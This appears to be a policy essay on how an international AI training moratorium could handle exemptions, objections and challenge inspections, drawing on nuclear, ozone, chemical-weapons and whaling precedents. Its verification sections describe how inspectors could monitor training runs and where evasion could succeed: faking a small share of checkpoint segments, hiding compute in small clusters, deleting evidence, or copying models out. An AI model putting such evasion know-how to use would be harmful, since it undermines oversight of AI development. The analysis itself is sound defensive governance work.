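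A state should have to give reasons for an objection as well as for a hold, and the treaty could list the acceptable ones, such as a training technique that the Technical Body has not approved, data that does not fit the stated purpose, or more computation than the purpose needs. This would help the Boston company, whose Chinese inspector could refuse without explanation. It would not work as well as the Goods Review List, because an expert can check whether a pump is on a list but can only forecast whether a medical model will gain general abilities.

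States could also object to part of a run, such as some of its training data, as they could to a single item in an Iraqi contract after 2002. But removing data changes the model, so the developer would have to decide whether the smaller run was still worth doing, and the experts might have to revise their forecast.

**Holds.** The UN limit of six months, or nine with an extension, is two or three times the length of a three-month training run. A single hold of up to 21 days, shared by all the members that want one, would bring the carmaker's longest wait to 51 days. After that, a government would have to object or let the exemption stand. If an expired hold counted as a refusal instead, as someone who shares MIRI's view of the danger might prefer, a government could stop any run by asking questions until time ran out, without having to defend a refusal. Either government could still object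 before the deadline, so approval by default would add little risk as long as both were paying attention.

**What objectors may see.** Applicants to the North Korea committee provide an itemised list of goods with quantities and values, along with details of the route, parties and payments and a plan to prevent diversion. The committee publishes the approved list, but an applicant can submit a full version for members and a redacted one for the public. The notice warns that redaction can delay purchases and deliveries because outsiders may be unable to verify the hidden parts.

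For each training run, every member state could get a summary of the purpose, planned FLOP, location, dates, data categories and their shares, and safeguards. Only the Technical Body and the inspectors would see the code and the data themselves. A state with just the summary could notice that 60% of the data for a "driving" model was web text, but it would miss a suspicious training method unless the Technical Body pointed it out. The Technical Body's recommendation should therefore mention any doubts its experts had.

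States outside the Council could have a weaker power, modelled on the carbon market. If any three of them objected within the 30 days, the Technical Body would have to re-examine the run and publish a short answer, but the objecting states could not block the run. Brazil, which has no vote under the MIRI draft, could get its concerns heard if it found two other countries that shared them. A country with secret intelligence might struggle to find those partners without revealing its source, so it would need a confidential way to warn the Technical Body.

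## What happened when states contested the 2008 nuclear trade exemption for India?

In September 2008 any of the 45 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group could have blocked an exemption that let India buy nuclear fuel and reactors. Six had asked for tougher conditions, but the United States badly wanted the exemption, and the last objectors gave way after three days of talks in Vienna. They won some changes to the text but no guarantee that trade would stop if India tested another nuclear weapon. The United States had a harder time with its own exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. It had to apply for each year's supply, and its allowance fell from about 9,550 tonnes in 2005 to 235 in 2016.

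### Why India needed an exemption

The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) export nuclear fuel, reactors and related equipment. They agree on export guidelines by consensus, and each government applies them to its own companies. The group began after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, breaking promises to Canada and the United States to use their exports only for peaceful purposes, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. In 1992 the group adopted a rule against most nuclear trade with a country unless inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could check all its nuclear facilities. These checks, known as safeguards, are meant to reveal whether anyone is diverting civilian material to weapons.

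The rule did not apply to the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states because they tested a weapon before 1967. India tested too late to qualify and never signed the treaty. It would not open its weapons plants to inspectors, so it could buy very little nuclear material or equipment from abroad.

On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh committed to reviving civil nuclear trade between India and other countries (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2006). India would put its civilian reactors under safeguards and keep its weapons programme outside them. Ireland's foreign minister told the Irish parliament that the suppliers had discussed the plan three times in the year after March 2006 (Oireachtas, 2007).

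Ireland raised concerns but would not take a final position until it had seen every part of the deal. That was reasonable, but it delayed the hard bargaining. By August 2008 Singh had risked his coalition government on the deal, and the IAEA's board had approved a safeguards agreement with India. Switzerland warned the board that this agreement and the suppliers' exemption would together end the non-proliferation regime as people knew it, according to a US diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks (*08UNVIEVIENNA437*). States that doubt an AI exemption would probably have more influence if they named their conditions before the applicant had committed so much.

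### The August meeting

The suppliers met in Vienna on 21 and 22 August to consider an American draft. The day before, New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, had given the US ambassador five conditions for supporting it, according to a cable in Scoop's *WikiLeaks* (2008). The ambassador warned that India might abandon the deal if the suppliers demanded too much. Goff suspected that France and Russia would put sales ahead of non-proliferation and wanted rules that bound every supplier. The embassy noted that he also faced an election and could not risk looking soft on nuclear weapons.

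At the meeting, New Zealand joined Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland in a common statement, which Varadarajan (2008) published in *NSG statement by the 'Gang of Six'*. The six said their amendments drew on existing UN resolutions, national laws and supply agreements and would not interfere with peaceful trade. Goff said in Scoop's *US-India civil nuclear agreement* that members proposed around 50 amendments in all, and the meeting ended without a decision. The United States then pressed India to accept some of the changes, but Indian officials kept the ones they considered fatal out of the second draft.

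### Three days in September

The suppliers met again on 4 September. Two days earlier, US congressman Howard Berman had released confidential answers in which the Bush administration told Congress that American promises of fuel would not protect India from the consequences of a nuclear test. Varadarajan (2008) reported in *Thirty words that saved the day* that New Zealand and Ireland asked why the group should accept less than the United States required in its own dealings with India.

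According to Pacific Forum (2019), the main obstacle by the end of the second day was whether the exemption should state that all cooperation would end automatically if India tested a nuclear weapon. India would not accept this condition, and Russia and France opposed it because they did not want a committee to make such a decision for them.

Germany, which chaired the group, had suggested that India restate its policies in a public declaration, which would reassure the doubters without becoming a formal condition. On 5 September the foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, declared that India remained committed to "a voluntary, unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India on the Civil Nuclear Initiative*, 2008). He also promised that India would not spread the technologies for enriching uranium and reprocessing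 spent fuel, which can produce material for bombs. None of this was new, but Norway, the Netherlands and others proposed that the exemption refer to the declaration, and India agreed.

The opposition then ended within a day. The Netherlands and Norway gave way on Friday, and Switzerland followed by 1 a.m. on Saturday. Japan, which had not been one of the six, came next, then China, and finally Austria, Ireland and New Zealand. Varadarajan (2008) reports in *Why China did what it did at NSG* that the group reached consensus at 11:56 that morning.

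Diplomats disagreed about China's role. A diplomat from the group of six told Varadarajan that China had quietly supported the objectors and proposed many small changes, apparently to cause delay, in the hope that India would walk away and the six would be blamed. China also wanted wording that might let other states, meaning Pakistan, seek a similar exemption, but almost nobody supported it. Another European diplomat thought China had never intended to block the deal and was mainly annoyed that Washington had not consulted it. China's foreign minister said he was "shocked" by reports that his country had obstructed the deal. These accounts are all consistent with China welcoming a failure but not wanting to cause one openly.

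The United States applied most of its pressure in the final hours. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice telephoned foreign officials throughout the talks, and Indian officials said a stream of urgent American diplomatic messages got the remaining objections withdrawn. According to the Arms Control Association, one delegate told Reuters that many members felt pushed into the decision and that nobody clapped when it passed.

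A month later Ireland's foreign minister, Micheál Martin, had to explain to the Oireachtas (2008) why his government had "reluctantly joined the consensus". He emphasised Ireland's isolation more than American pressure. Ireland belonged to a seven-country coalition for nuclear disarmament, but only New Zealand had worked alongside it to improve the deal. Brazil and South Africa strongly supported India. Sweden and Mexico would not block the deal, and Egypt was not a member of the suppliers' group. An opposition politician, Michael D. Higgins, accused the government of giving in, and pointed out that Ireland had the same vote as each of the other 44 members.

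### What did the objectors win?

New Zealand's five conditions are a useful test because Goff set them out before the bargaining. The right-hand column below comes from the final text, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008).

| What New Zealand wanted | What the exemption provides |
|---|---|
| Every supplier imposes sanctions if India tests | A reference to India's moratorium, and a meeting if any member thinks one is needed |
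| Wider IAEA inspection powers as a condition of supply | A note that India has promised to accept them for its civilian facilities |
| Limits on enrichment and reprocessing technology | The group's existing guidelines, which ask suppliers to show restraint |
| A review and reporting mechanism, perhaps every two years | Reports on approved sales at each plenary meeting and regular consultations, but no expiry date |
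| A right for every supplier to get its goods back if India ends safeguards | No specific provision |

The objectors also got some assurances outside the text. Members privately agreed not to sell India sensitive technology in the "foreseeable future", according to a Washington Post story relayed in Rediff's *Behind-the-scene truth of NSG waiver* (2008). Several governments also issued their own interpretations of the exemption. New Zealand said it expected the exemption to become "null and void" if India conducted a nuclear test, and Japan said the logical consequence of a test would be to end trade.

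These statements did not bind anyone else. At the urging of Argentina and Brazil, the final text describes India's commitments as the basis of the exemption but adds "without prejudice to national positions thereon". Indian officials thought this wording gave friendly suppliers more room to keep trading if others wanted to stop. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a blog on nuclear policy, warned that India believed it had secured a fuel supply that would continue after a nuclear test, while the suppliers believed they could cut India off.

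The group decides by consensus, so Ireland alone could have stopped the exemption until it passed on 6 September. Since then, any one of India's suppliers, such as Russia or France, has been able to keep it in force for everyone, even if the other 44 members wanted to end it. Each country can still halt its own sales, and American law requires the United States to do so after an Indian nuclear test unless the president intervenes.

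The objectors later had more success on enrichment and reprocessing technology. In June 2011 the group restricted this technology to countries that have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India has not signed. The Hindu's *NSG all set to up-end India's clean waiver* described the plan as undoing part of the 2008 exemption. A rule that applied to every buyer was evidently easier to pass than one aimed at India during the negotiations over its exemption.

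### Suppliers, Pakistan and the membership bid

The US Congress approved the American agreement with India within a month of the exemption, and France and Russia soon signed their own. Britain also developed a strong civil nuclear relationship with India, a minister told parliament (*Monday 29th November 2010*, Burt, 2010). Japan waited until 2016 to sign, and recorded in a note to its agreement that it could end cooperation if India broke its 2008 commitments. Australia signed in 2014 but did not settle the administrative details that allow uranium sales until 9 July 2026, according to *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years* (Dutta, 2026). The exemption let suppliers trade with India but did not oblige them to, so cautious governments could set their own terms.

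China never obtained an exemption for Pakistan, but it sold Pakistan reactors anyway. Two days after the vote, Dawn's *China supported Pakistan at NSG* quoted China's foreign minister as hoping that the group would "equally address the aspirations of all parties". China later built two more reactors at Chashma and two larger ones near Karachi, and work on another at Chashma began in December 2024. China argued that the sales fell under agreements it had made with Pakistan before joining the group in 2004. The United States disputed this at first, but the group could not act against China without China's consent. The Indian exemption made it harder to object to the sales, though China had supplied Pakistan since the 1990s and might well have continued without it.

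India also wanted to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which would have given it a say over future rules and any exemption for Pakistan. The United States announced its support in November 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. India applied in 2016, but China insisted that members must have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and several smaller countries had similar objections. New Zealand seemed to drop its opposition in March 2025, according to *Luxon quick to give away principled position on nukes* (2025), a critical press release from the New Zealand Labour Party, the country's main opposition party. In 2026 India was still outside the group and gathering promises of support. India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* reports one from Slovakia.

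Opposition to the exemption collapsed in three days in 2008, while opposition to India's membership has lasted ten years. The most obvious difference is China, which let small states lead the opposition in 2008 and left them exposed to American pressure, but has openly led it on membership. A small country can probably keep objecting for much longer when a powerful one shares its objection.

### Did the exemption strengthen or weaken the rule?

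Supporters argued that the old rule had stopped working. Martin quoted Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who said that suppliers had adopted it to persuade India, Pakistan and Israel to give up nuclear weapons. None of them was going to, so the rule had become a punishment instead of an inducement. The deal would raise the number of Indian reactors under safeguards from six to 14 out of 22, and would cover all future civilian reactors. India also promised to follow the group's export rules. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, supported the deal.

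Kimball (2008), who led the Arms Control Association, called the exemption "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". India had limited uranium of its own, and every tonne it imported for power stations would free a domestic tonne for bombs. Pakistan would then feel it had to build more weapons. In *Missed Opportunity*, Squassoni (2008) also thought the suppliers had dealt the non-proliferation regime a serious blow. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons in return for access to trade could now see India getting the same access without disarming.

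Supporters can point to reactors that inspectors now visit and previously could not. But the inspections do not stop India from making bomb material at the sites it kept outside the deal, so Kimball's point about uranium still holds. The worst predictions for the rule itself have not come true. The group has given no other country a similar exemption, and India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. The lack of tests is weak evidence that the exemption's conditions restrained India, because its testing moratorium was already ten years old when the group approved the exemption.

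### If the United States wanted an AI exemption

Suppose the United States asked to train a model with 10^26 FLOP at a national laboratory and described the project as safety research. Under the MIRI draft, China could veto the request, but no third country could. Giving more countries a veto might make little difference if the United States badly wanted the exemption and China did not object. In 2008, most of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 45 members had already accepted the India deal, and the remaining few had to decide whether to defy the United States.

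The treaty could instead set standard conditions for every exemption before anyone applied. One condition could end permission automatically if a developer exceeded its approved FLOP or switched to a banned training technique. Ireland and New Zealand sought a similar clause from India, which had powerful supporters and had already spent three years on the deal. Negotiators would find it easier to agree on the clause before they knew whose training run it would stop first. An institution would still have to establish that a breach had occurred.

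The treaty should also list any existing projects that are allowed to continue. Otherwise a government could claim that an old agreement covers each new project, as China did in Pakistan.

India's suppliers can keep its exemption in force, a problem that an expiry date would address. The holder would need new consent to keep the exemption, so a deadlock would end it instead of preserving it. The methyl bromide exemptions worked this way.

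### Methyl bromide and the Montreal Protocol

Farmers used methyl bromide to kill pests in the soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, and millers used it against insects. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005. Governments could still ask for "critical-use" exemptions. They had to show that users had no technically and economically feasible alternative, that losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market, and that they were trying to develop and adopt substitutes.

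A government sent its request to keep using methyl bromide to a committee of technical experts, who compared it with what growers elsewhere managed without the chemical. The experts recommended an amount for each use, often less than the government wanted. The treaty's members then bargained over the total at their annual meeting. Permission normally covered one year, and there was no exemption unless the members agreed to one.

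In November 2003 the members could not agree on exemptions for 2005, largely because of the size of the American request, and had to hold a special meeting the following March. They allowed the United States about 8,940 tonnes but let it produce or import only about 7,660, with the rest to come from existing stocks. A later decision raised the total. The percentages below compare each year's allowance with American consumption in 1991, which was about 25,500 tonnes.

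| Year of use | US request (tonnes) | Approved (tonnes) | Share of 1991 consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10,750 | 9,550 | 37% |
| 2008 | 6,420 | 5,360 | 21% |
| 2012 | 1,180 | 1,020 | 4% |
| 2016 | 235 | 235 | 0.9% |

In the first three of these years, the review cut the American request by between 11% and 17%. The request fell by 98% over the whole period, and the United States did not apply for 2017. The annual review probably contributed, because growers who had to justify their use of methyl bromide every year had a reason to test substitutes. Better substitutes would have reduced demand anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the review caused. A comparison with quarantine treatment of traded goods suggests it had some effect, since the treaty sets no annual limit on methyl bromide for that purpose and its use remained at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year worldwide.

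The procedure was weaker inside the United States. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency for allowing new production while companies still held large stocks. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the treaty members' decisions on exemptions were not law that American courts could enforce. If an AI treaty's Technical Body attached conditions to an American exemption, Congress would also need to make those conditions binding under American law.

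AI exemptions would also be harder to shrink by bargaining. Cutting methyl bromide use by 10% reduces the damage to the ozone layer by about 10%, so compromising on the amount makes sense. But a training run with 10% less computation might produce a model that is just as dangerous. Growers could also switch to other pesticides, whereas AI developers would probably want larger runs every year.

Annual renewal would not constrain a single three-month training run, which would end before the next review. It would suit a standing permission, such as one for the Chinese carmaker to train a new driving model every year. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the carmaker's limit of 4 × 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year to keep its models from becoming more capable.

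## When could a rival state demand an inspection of an exempted run?

A challenge inspection is an on-site inspection at short notice, which one state requests because it suspects another of a breach. It can settle complaints that a run is breaking the terms of its exemption, but not complaints that the exemption should never have been granted. Suppose the Chinese carmaker has its exemption for a driving model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the United States objects halfway through the run. If the United States suspects that the carmaker is using undeclared chips or has added web text to its data, inspectors can check this at the data centre. But a visit will not resolve the disagreement if the United States objects to the exemption itself because it thinks so much training will give any model general abilities.

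Inspectors could still find evidence that a forecast was wrong. They might test the half-trained driving model and discover that it writes good essays, which the officials who approved it had not expected. But the carmaker would have broken no rule unless its exemption limited the model's general abilities. Drafters could turn such forecasts into conditions, for example by setting a maximum score on tests of general knowledge. Inspectors could then check whether the model had exceeded that score.

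### Who would need a challenge inspection?

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would seldom need to demand an inspection of a declared run, because their inspectors would already be on site and Article VII requires continuous verification there. But Article VII also allows less physical access for foreign inspectors at sites that are sensitive for national security. If the United States trained its 10^26 FLOP model at a national laboratory, China might see less of that run than of a much smaller commercial one. Brazil would have no inspectors at either site and no right to see the Technical Body's files.

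A rival might also suspect that an exemption was being used to hide work elsewhere. The carmaker could copy its half-trained model to a secret data centre and continue training it on different data. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, six of which include challenge inspections. It concludes that hidden computing capacity would be the hardest part to police as the amount needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The carmaker's whole run needs only about 520 H100s for three months, based on Scher and colleagues' assumptions about these chips.

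*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that inspectors would struggle to find well-hidden sites, including underwater ones, or training spread over many small clusters. A state has to know roughly where to send the inspectors, so it would often depend on a whistleblower.

### Three ways to decide on an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes inspections very hard to stop. Article IX (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) lets any member request an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and preparations begin as soon as the paperwork is complete. The convention's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to cancel the inspection, which requires three-quarters of the council, or 31 votes, to find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes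 part in the decision.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the Council's 51 members vote for it within 96 hours, according to the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996). The two states in the dispute may speak but not vote. The accusing state must rely on the treaty's own monitoring stations, which detect signals such as seismic waves and radioactive particles, or on technical information a government has collected itself, for instance by satellite. No government has used this procedure because the treaty has not entered into force.

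Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Article X of their draft changes the most important feature by requiring the Executive Council to approve each inspection by consensus. The United States and China must therefore both agree to any inspection.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
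| Council vote | 31 of 41 to stop it | 30 of 51 to approve it | Both members to approve it |
| Time for the vote | 12 hours | 96 hours | No limit |
| Can the accused state vote? | No | No | Yes, if it is on the Council |
| When inspectors get in | Usually within 27 hours of reaching the country for a declared site, up to 108 for others | They reach the country within six days of the request | Within 24 hours of the Council's decision |
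| Length of the visit | 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more | 60 days, with a possible 70 more | Not specified |
| Who inspects | Nobody from either state | A team chosen by the Director-General | People approved by both states |
| Limit on abuse | The accuser may have to pay | The accuser may have to pay, or lose its right to request inspections or sit on the Council | At most 20 inspections a year in each country |

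Suppose the United States wanted to inspect the Chinese carmaker, and both countries sat on the Council. Under the chemical weapons rule, 39 members could vote, and China would have 12 hours to persuade 31 of them to call the request frivolous, abusive or out of scope. That would be nearly impossible if the United States had any real evidence. Under the test-ban rule, the United States would need the votes of 30 of the remaining 49 members, so China could block the inspection by persuading 20 to abstain. Abstaining would be easy for a government that depends on Chinese trade, because it would not have to say that China is innocent. Under the MIRI draft, China could refuse the inspection.

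The difference would matter most to a weaker country. If the United States and China both wanted to inspect a data centre in Brazil, the MIRI draft would give Brazil 24 hours to open it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rule treats Brazil and the United States alike on paper, but the American law that implements the convention lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security. The convention contains no such right, so a refusal would put the United States in breach, but the inspectors still could not enter.

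Drafters could apply the chemical weapons rule, which bars both the accuser and the accused from voting, even to a Council of two. If the United States accused China, nobody could vote to stop the inspection, so it would go ahead. Excluding the accused is easier to accept here than in a finding of violation, because the accuser gets only a visit and a report. Combined with the draft's limit of 20 inspections a year, this seems the most useful change negotiators could make to Article X. But both governments would still have to open sensitive data centres on a rival's accusation alone, and they might refuse to sign for that reason.

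*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could instead approve search warrants. A judge could weigh secret evidence without fifty governments seeing it. But the host could delay the appointment, so the treaty would need judges appointed before any dispute began.

### A right that nobody has used

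Scher confirmed in June 2026 that no state had ever used its right to a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. States have nevertheless made many accusations. Cuba, for example, has accused the United States of violating the convention at Guantanamo Bay. Some officials and analysts warned years ago that if no state used the right, it would lose its credibility and stop deterring violations.

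The rules may explain some of this reluctance. A state has to explain what it suspects and provide the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy or an intercepted conversation. It also risks the inspectors finding nothing, perhaps because the host has cleaned up. Under the rules in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. If the two sides disagree about the boundary of an undeclared site, the host can keep inspectors out for another four and a half days. An inspection that took all the time allowed would end eight days after the team arrived, according to the timeline in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006).

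If inspectors found no violation, the accuser would be embarrassed, and the Council would have to consider whether it had abused its right to request an inspection. The accused state could also request an inspection in return. A government can avoid these risks by asking for a clarification instead, but it would then get only the accused state's own account.

The United States and its allies could have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018, after a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, but they launched airstrikes a week later. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested the inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the targets. But governments that trust their intelligence enough to bomb a site may see little to gain from an inspection that could contradict it.

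The same choice would arise under the MIRI draft before a state took protective action. Article XII does not list a challenge inspection among the steps to try first, but drafters could add one. The United States would then normally have to ask to see the carmaker's data centre before attacking it, and other governments would at least learn something if China refused.

Nobody has used the chemical weapons procedure to request an inspection in nearly three decades. It is hard to know whether this means the procedure has failed, because some governments may have obeyed the convention for fear of an inspection. But a country deciding whether to cheat on an AI moratorium would probably notice the lack of requests.

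### What could inspectors learn about a training run?

The simplest thing to check is the number of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests counting them and comparing their unique identifiers with a register, and estimates that this could be ready in under a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though labour-intensive. If the carmaker had declared 520 H100s for three months and inspectors found 1,500 running, it would have to account for the other 980.

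A chip count shows only what the carmaker could have computed. Power and network records would help show how busy the chips had been. To learn whether the carmaker had trained the declared model on the declared data, inspectors would need its code, its data and its checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. A chemical plant may keep traces of a banned substance after a hurried clean-up, but a developer can delete a checkpoint in seconds, so even the MIRI draft's 24 hours would be plenty of time to destroy evidence. The most important evidence therefore has to be secured before anyone requests an inspection.

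One way to do this is with hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying AI training, uses them in four steps:

1. The developer divides the run into segments and records the model at the start and end of each one, along with the data used.
2. It publishes a hash that covers these records, so it cannot change them later without detection.
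3. A random draw, which nobody can predict when the hash is published, selects some segments for checking.
4. A verifier restarts training from the beginning of each selected segment and measures how close the result comes to the recorded end.

The random draw lets the verifier repeat a small part of the run instead of all of it. If the carmaker had faked 5% of its segments, checking 60 would catch a fake about 95% of the time, since 0.95^60 is roughly 0.05. If it had faked only one segment in a thousand, the same 60 checks would catch a fake about 6% of the time. This low detection rate might matter, because a little extra training can change a model considerably.

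*SciCheck* also saves space by deleting the segments the draw does not select. An inspector who arrived two months into the run could not go back and choose different segments. A treaty would need to make developers keep every checkpoint until the deadline for challenges had passed.

The system in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) also lets an outsider ask whether a particular piece of data went into a model. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters, and at the largest size it slowed training by at most 19%. By comparison, DeepSeek-V3, which took slightly less computation than the carmaker's run would, has 671 billion parameters. The system can show that a developer left something out only if the verifier has access to the training data as well as the model. The practical version also relies on a disguised program on the developer's computers,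 which Liu and Sharma assume the developer cannot tamper with. That assumption may be reasonable for a researcher who wants to exaggerate a result, but a government with a large intelligence agency is a much stronger opponent. Purely mathematical proofs would avoid this problem, but Liu and Sharma consider them usually too slow.

To check for unapproved techniques, inspectors would have to read the training code. Scher suggests that an AI system could do this and report only suspected violations, which would keep the rest of the code secret. But inspectors would have to confirm that the system had been given the code the carmaker actually ran, and that nobody had manipulated it into missing a violation. They could also interview the engineers, as inspectors can under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because an engineer may be the only person willing to mention a second data centre.

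Proving that the carmaker did nothing else with its chips is harder. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that would keep verifiable records of their activity, including the computation, data and parameters of a training run. If the records covered nearly everything a data centre did, they could also show that no other large run took place there. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that ideal versions of such controls would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors could establish how many chips the carmaker had, and probably whether it had kept broadly honest records, but they could not rule out a small, well-planned deception.

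### Protecting secrets during an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host limit what inspectors see through a system called managed access. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of entering them all. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden parts have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The inspectors' report describes how much access they got, so other governments can draw their own conclusions if the host hid everything.

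The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules would need rewriting for AI. A chemical weapons inspector can learn a good deal from pipes and tanks while the computers are off, but an AI inspector would learn little from rows of identical servers. The exit rules would also be too weak. The convention does not let inspectors search people leaving the site, which makes sense when they are looking for drums of chemicals, but a trained model can fit on a drive in someone's pocket. The MIRI draft allows searches of people but has no provision on copying the model out over the network.

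*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that could help inspectors by hashing everything that entered or left a data centre by cable and sending them only the hashes. The operator could monitor the outgoing line to check that it carried nothing else. If a dispute arose later, the operator would have to produce the original data, and a secure facility would check it without showing it to the inspectors. The device would not stop a secret training run, but it would make the results hard to smuggle out by cable. It is still a design, and a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration version.

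Checkpoints are the most sensitive evidence, because anyone who gets a copy has the model. The MIRI draft's rules on them seem to conflict. Under Article XIII, states will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. But Article IV lets the Technical Body demand checkpoints, and Article X requires it to give the United States and China all the information it receives, without filtering. On a literal reading, an American company that handed over a checkpoint for inspection would also be handing it to China. Negotiators should exclude checkpoints from the Article X rule and have inspectors test them at the data centre and take away only the scores.

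National law can also limit access. Under Bureau of Industry and Security rules, a chemical weapons challenge inspection at an American site requires consent or a criminal warrant. To get a warrant, the government would have to show a judge probable cause, which could be difficult if China had accused the Boston company and would not reveal its source. The treaty could avoid this problem by requiring every developer to consent to inspections in writing before receiving an exemption.

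## Could a state take another state's exemption to a court or panel?

A state could challenge another state's exemption before a court or panel only if both governments had already agreed to let it hear such cases. The closest precedent is Australia's lawsuit over the permits that Japan gave its own whalers for scientific research. The International Court of Justice ruled against Japan in 2014, almost four years after Australia sued, but Japan soon started a new research programme and prevented the Court from hearing a case about it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) gives an accused state fewer ways to avoid a case, although since 2019 the loser has been able to block a ruling by appealing to a body that has no judges. The United States and China have both resisted the International Court of Justice, so they would be more likely to accept panels created by the moratorium treaty.

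### Japan's permits for scientific whaling

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, made up of the governments in the 1946 whaling convention, voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero. Japan objected, which freed it from the ban, but withdrew its objection in 1986 under American pressure. The following season it began killing whales in the Antarctic for research.

Article VIII of the whaling convention lets any government permit its own nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers it thinks fit. The commission's Scientific Committee can comment on a proposed permit but cannot stop it, and the whalers may sell the meat. An AI treaty with the same rule would let each government exempt its own developers for safety research and let them sell the resulting models.

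Japan killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years under its first Antarctic programme, JARPA, according to the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). Its successor, JARPA II, began in 2005 with annual targets of 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks, and had no end date. Australia sued Japan on 31 May 2010, arguing that JARPA II was not really a research programme and so broke the whaling moratorium. New Zealand later intervened to give its reading of the whaling convention.

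The whaling convention does not send disputes to any court, so Australia could sue Japan only because both countries had separately declared that they accepted the Court's jurisdiction over disputes in general. Japan argued that the case fell under an exception in Australia's declaration for disputed maritime boundaries, but the judges unanimously disagreed.

### How the Court tested the permits

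The judges decided for themselves whether Japan's programme involved scientific research, broadly understood, though they declined to define science. They then asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. They would not judge whether those aims were important or whether Japan had chosen the best method. It did not matter if some officials had other motives, provided the research aims alone could justify the number of whales killed.

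JARPA II passed the first part of the test and failed the second, mainly because Japan could not explain its catch targets. Japan had calculated in its research plan that researchers needed at least 131 fin whales and 131 humpbacks a year to detect a certain change in the age at which the animals matured, yet it set both targets at 50. Japan's expert witness, Lars Walløe, called the fin whale proposal "not very well conceived", partly because the ships could take only smaller fin whales, according to the International Court of Justice's full judgment, *Whaling in the Antarctic*.

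To work out a sample size for minke whales, researchers must choose how small a change they want to detect and how quickly. Japan's choices kept producing a figure of around 850, and the plan gave little or no reason for most of those choices. Australia said Japan had picked the total first and fitted the statistics to it, and the judges thought the evidence supported this.

The catches also did not match the plan. Japan killed 853 minke whales in the first season but only 103 in 2012–13, and it took 18 fin whales and no humpbacks in seven seasons. Japan blamed sabotage by activists and a fire on its main ship, among other things. But it never revised its aims or targets, and it said it could get useful results from the smaller catch, which suggested the targets had been too high. By then the programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales and produced two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which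 addressed its stated aims.

The Court ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four. It ordered Japan to revoke the JARPA II permits and issue no more under that programme. Payne (2014) points out in *Australia v. Japan* that the ruling did not forbid research whaling in general or affect Japan's separate hunt in the North Pacific.

### The dissenting judges

The four dissenters thought the majority had taken over the work of scientists. Judge Owada of Japan argued that the convention left the design of research to the government issuing the permit, and that the Court should presume good faith unless Australia proved otherwise. He said the majority had in practice made Japan justify itself. Judge Abraham would have intervened only if the methods clearly did not match the aims. Judge Bennouna objected that the Court had not shown the whaling to be commercial, and Judge Yusuf noted that the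 Scientific Committee had found some of the data useful.

Owada also traced the reasonableness test to a WTO dispute over beef treated with hormones. In that case, the WTO's appeal judges said a panel should check whether coherent reasoning and respectable science supported a government's risk assessment, but should not make a new assessment. Owada thought the majority claimed to follow this rule but did the opposite.

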